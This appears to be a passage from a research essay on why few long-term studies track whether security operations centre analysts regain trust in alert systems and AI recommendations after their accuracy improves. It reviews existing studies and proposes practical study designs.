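A simulated analyst will escalate all of those false positives. Real analysts might start ignoring the recommendations within a week, which would undo much of the benefit. The postponed study would have replaced assumptions about people with data, but it would not have followed them over time. Each participant was to judge the same set of alerts three times with different displays, without learning which answers were right, so the study would not have shown whether analysts begin to ignore the recommendations.

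Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, did test people, but in a simulated SOC and in a single session each, and not all of the participants were professional analysts. They say this design avoided the logistical and ethical constraints of working in a live SOC. Their main finding was that participants who met misleading recommendations early on kept checking and overriding the AI after its advice had improved, while others came to accept nearly everything it suggested.

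The experiment ended too soon to tell whether the sceptics were still sceptical the next morning. The comparison is also hard to interpret because, according to the paper, everyone saw the same alerts in the same order and so should have encountered the same early errors. Perhaps the sceptics were the people who noticed them. If so, they may have been more skilled or cautious than the others before the experiment began, and that, rather than the early errors, could explain why they kept checking.

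### Who gains from an answer

Security vendors could study recovery more easily than anyone, because they hold alerts and verdicts from many customers. The Microsoft collection alone draws on about 6,100 organisations. But to show that trust had recovered, a vendor would first have to show how bad its alerts used to be and how many of them customers had ignored.

Vendors do run trials that might make their products look good. In Microsoft's trial of its Security Copilot assistant, 149 novice analysts worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate with it. The 2026 survey gives this result less weight than peer-reviewed work because Microsoft was testing its own product and the trial was not blinded. The result may well be right, but novices haven't spent a year dealing with false alerts, so the trial can't show how analysts with that experience would respond.

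Academics have different reasons to avoid these studies. Measuring trust for six months before a fix and a year after it, along with arranging access and analysing the results, could take up most of a doctorate, and the study might find nothing. The survey found very few well-documented negative or null results among the studies it covered. A finding that trust had not recovered after a year would be very useful, but it might be harder to publish than a tool that outperforms others on a benchmark.

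The SOC fieldwork suggests that these pressures are not overwhelming. It had a research grant, according to *Bringing Anthropology into Cybersecurity* (Ou, Wesch and McHugh, 2015). It also produced publications along the way, including *A Tale of Three Security Operation Centers* and *Turning Contradictions into Innovations* (Sundaramurthy, McHugh and colleagues, 2016), which used the experience to explain why some of the team's new tools had worked and others had failed. Sundaramurthy's thesis on the fieldwork recommends long-term participant observation for security research in general. So a long project need not mean years without a publication, at least when the researchers are free to report whatever they find along the way, though a trial with one main result at the end is riskier.

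### Have researchers chosen easier questions?

The obstacles may be partly an excuse, because several research teams have obtained long records from real workplaces, including some in security, but used them to study something else.

| Long study | Length | What the researchers followed | What a study of recovery would also need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders and drug alerts in New York clinics | 3.5 years | Whether clinicians accepted each alert | Alerts that clearly improved |
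| Phishing tests at one company | 15 months | Clicks on fake emails by more than 14,000 employees | A monitor whose alerts employees could learn to trust |
| Alerts at the supercomputing centre | Over 4 years | 115.6 million alerts and their causes | Each analyst's responses |
| GPT-4 at one SOC | 10 months | 3,090 queries from 45 analysts | Trust ratings and a known change in quality |
| Fieldwork in five SOCs | 4 years | How analysts work, by working with them | Regular counts of alerts opened and ignored |

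The best evidence for this view comes from hospitals. Their records are at least as confidential as a SOC's and their staff are just as busy, yet researchers have followed clinicians' responses to alerts for years. Hospitals do have one big advantage, because a patient's later diagnosis often reveals whether an ignored alert was right, while an intrusion that nobody investigates may never be discovered.

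Research on driving is a weaker example. According to *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), most studies of the factors that affect drivers' trust measured it only before and after an experiment.

The lack of long studies is harder to excuse in laboratory research. Researchers can invite students back every week for two months without a company's permission, and they can do the same online. Participants would cost more and some would drop out, but researchers would avoid the problems with confidential data, vendors and managers. Cost and habit must largely explain why so many experiments last an hour.

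Opportunities have come up in SOCs as well. Uetz and colleagues tested risk-based alerting, in which software adds up the suspicious signs about a user or machine and triggers a review only when the total is high enough. They cite one organisation that reported its true positive rate rising from 7% to 33% after it adopted the method, and another whose false positive rate fell from 78% to 48%. If these rates are shares of alerts, as they seem to be, precision rose by about 26 percentage points at the first organisation and 30 at the second.

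Those improvements were large and happened at known times, in teams that had been receiving bad alerts. The organisations' old tickets might still show whether analysts began to open more alerts and how long it took. Uetz and colleagues describe the reports as anecdotal, and organisations where the method failed have less reason to talk about it. But such cases suggest that a lack of records is a bigger obstacle for researchers than a lack of natural experiments.

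The obstacles probably explain why there are no large controlled trials in SOCs, while researchers' choices explain much of the rest of the shortage. Most of the studies in the 2026 survey set out to build better filters, and researchers doing that kind of work leave the analyst's response to others.

### Arrangements that could work

Embedding a researcher in the team has worked several times. The researcher can offer something in return, such as a tool that takes over tedious searches, and sees things that the logs don't record. But a researcher who keeps improving the software also changes what the study is meant to measure. To avoid this, the researcher could help with other work and leave the repaired monitor alone, while someone outside the team analyses the records.

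University SOCs are a natural place to start, because the researchers and the analysts share an employer and an ethics board. Student analysts tend to leave within a year or two, but researchers could still study how trust recovers over a few months. The new students who keep joining could serve as a comparison group with no experience of the old alerts.

Shared logs would reach more people if they contained the right details. A study of recovery would need everything on the survey's list, plus a consistent code for each analyst, the date of every rule change and a record of the alerts that nobody opened. In a team of nine, though, a colleague who remembers the shift rota could work out who most of the codes belong to.

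It may therefore be better for researchers to give SOCs the analysis software than to ask for their data. Uetz and colleagues have published their software so that a SOC can run it on its own alerts. A researcher could do the same with a program that measures how trust recovers, and each SOC would send back only its average change and the uncertainty around it. Four SOCs with five analysts each could supply the roughly 19 people needed for a simple before-and-after comparison without sharing any tickets.

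Open-source projects have less reason to keep reports private. The curl project publishes many of the reports it receives, including invalid ones, along with the maintainers' replies. A researcher could use these to track how quickly and thoroughly the maintainers answered as the reports got worse and then better. The researcher could also ask the maintainers each month how many of the next 20 reports they expected to be real.

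The easiest way to run such a study is to agree on the measurements before anyone changes the alert rules. An organisation that is about to replace or retune a monitor could save the previous six months of tickets, write down what it will count, and promise to publish the result whatever it is. Asking ten analysts two questions a week about their trust, at ten seconds a question, would take the whole team less than three hours over a year.
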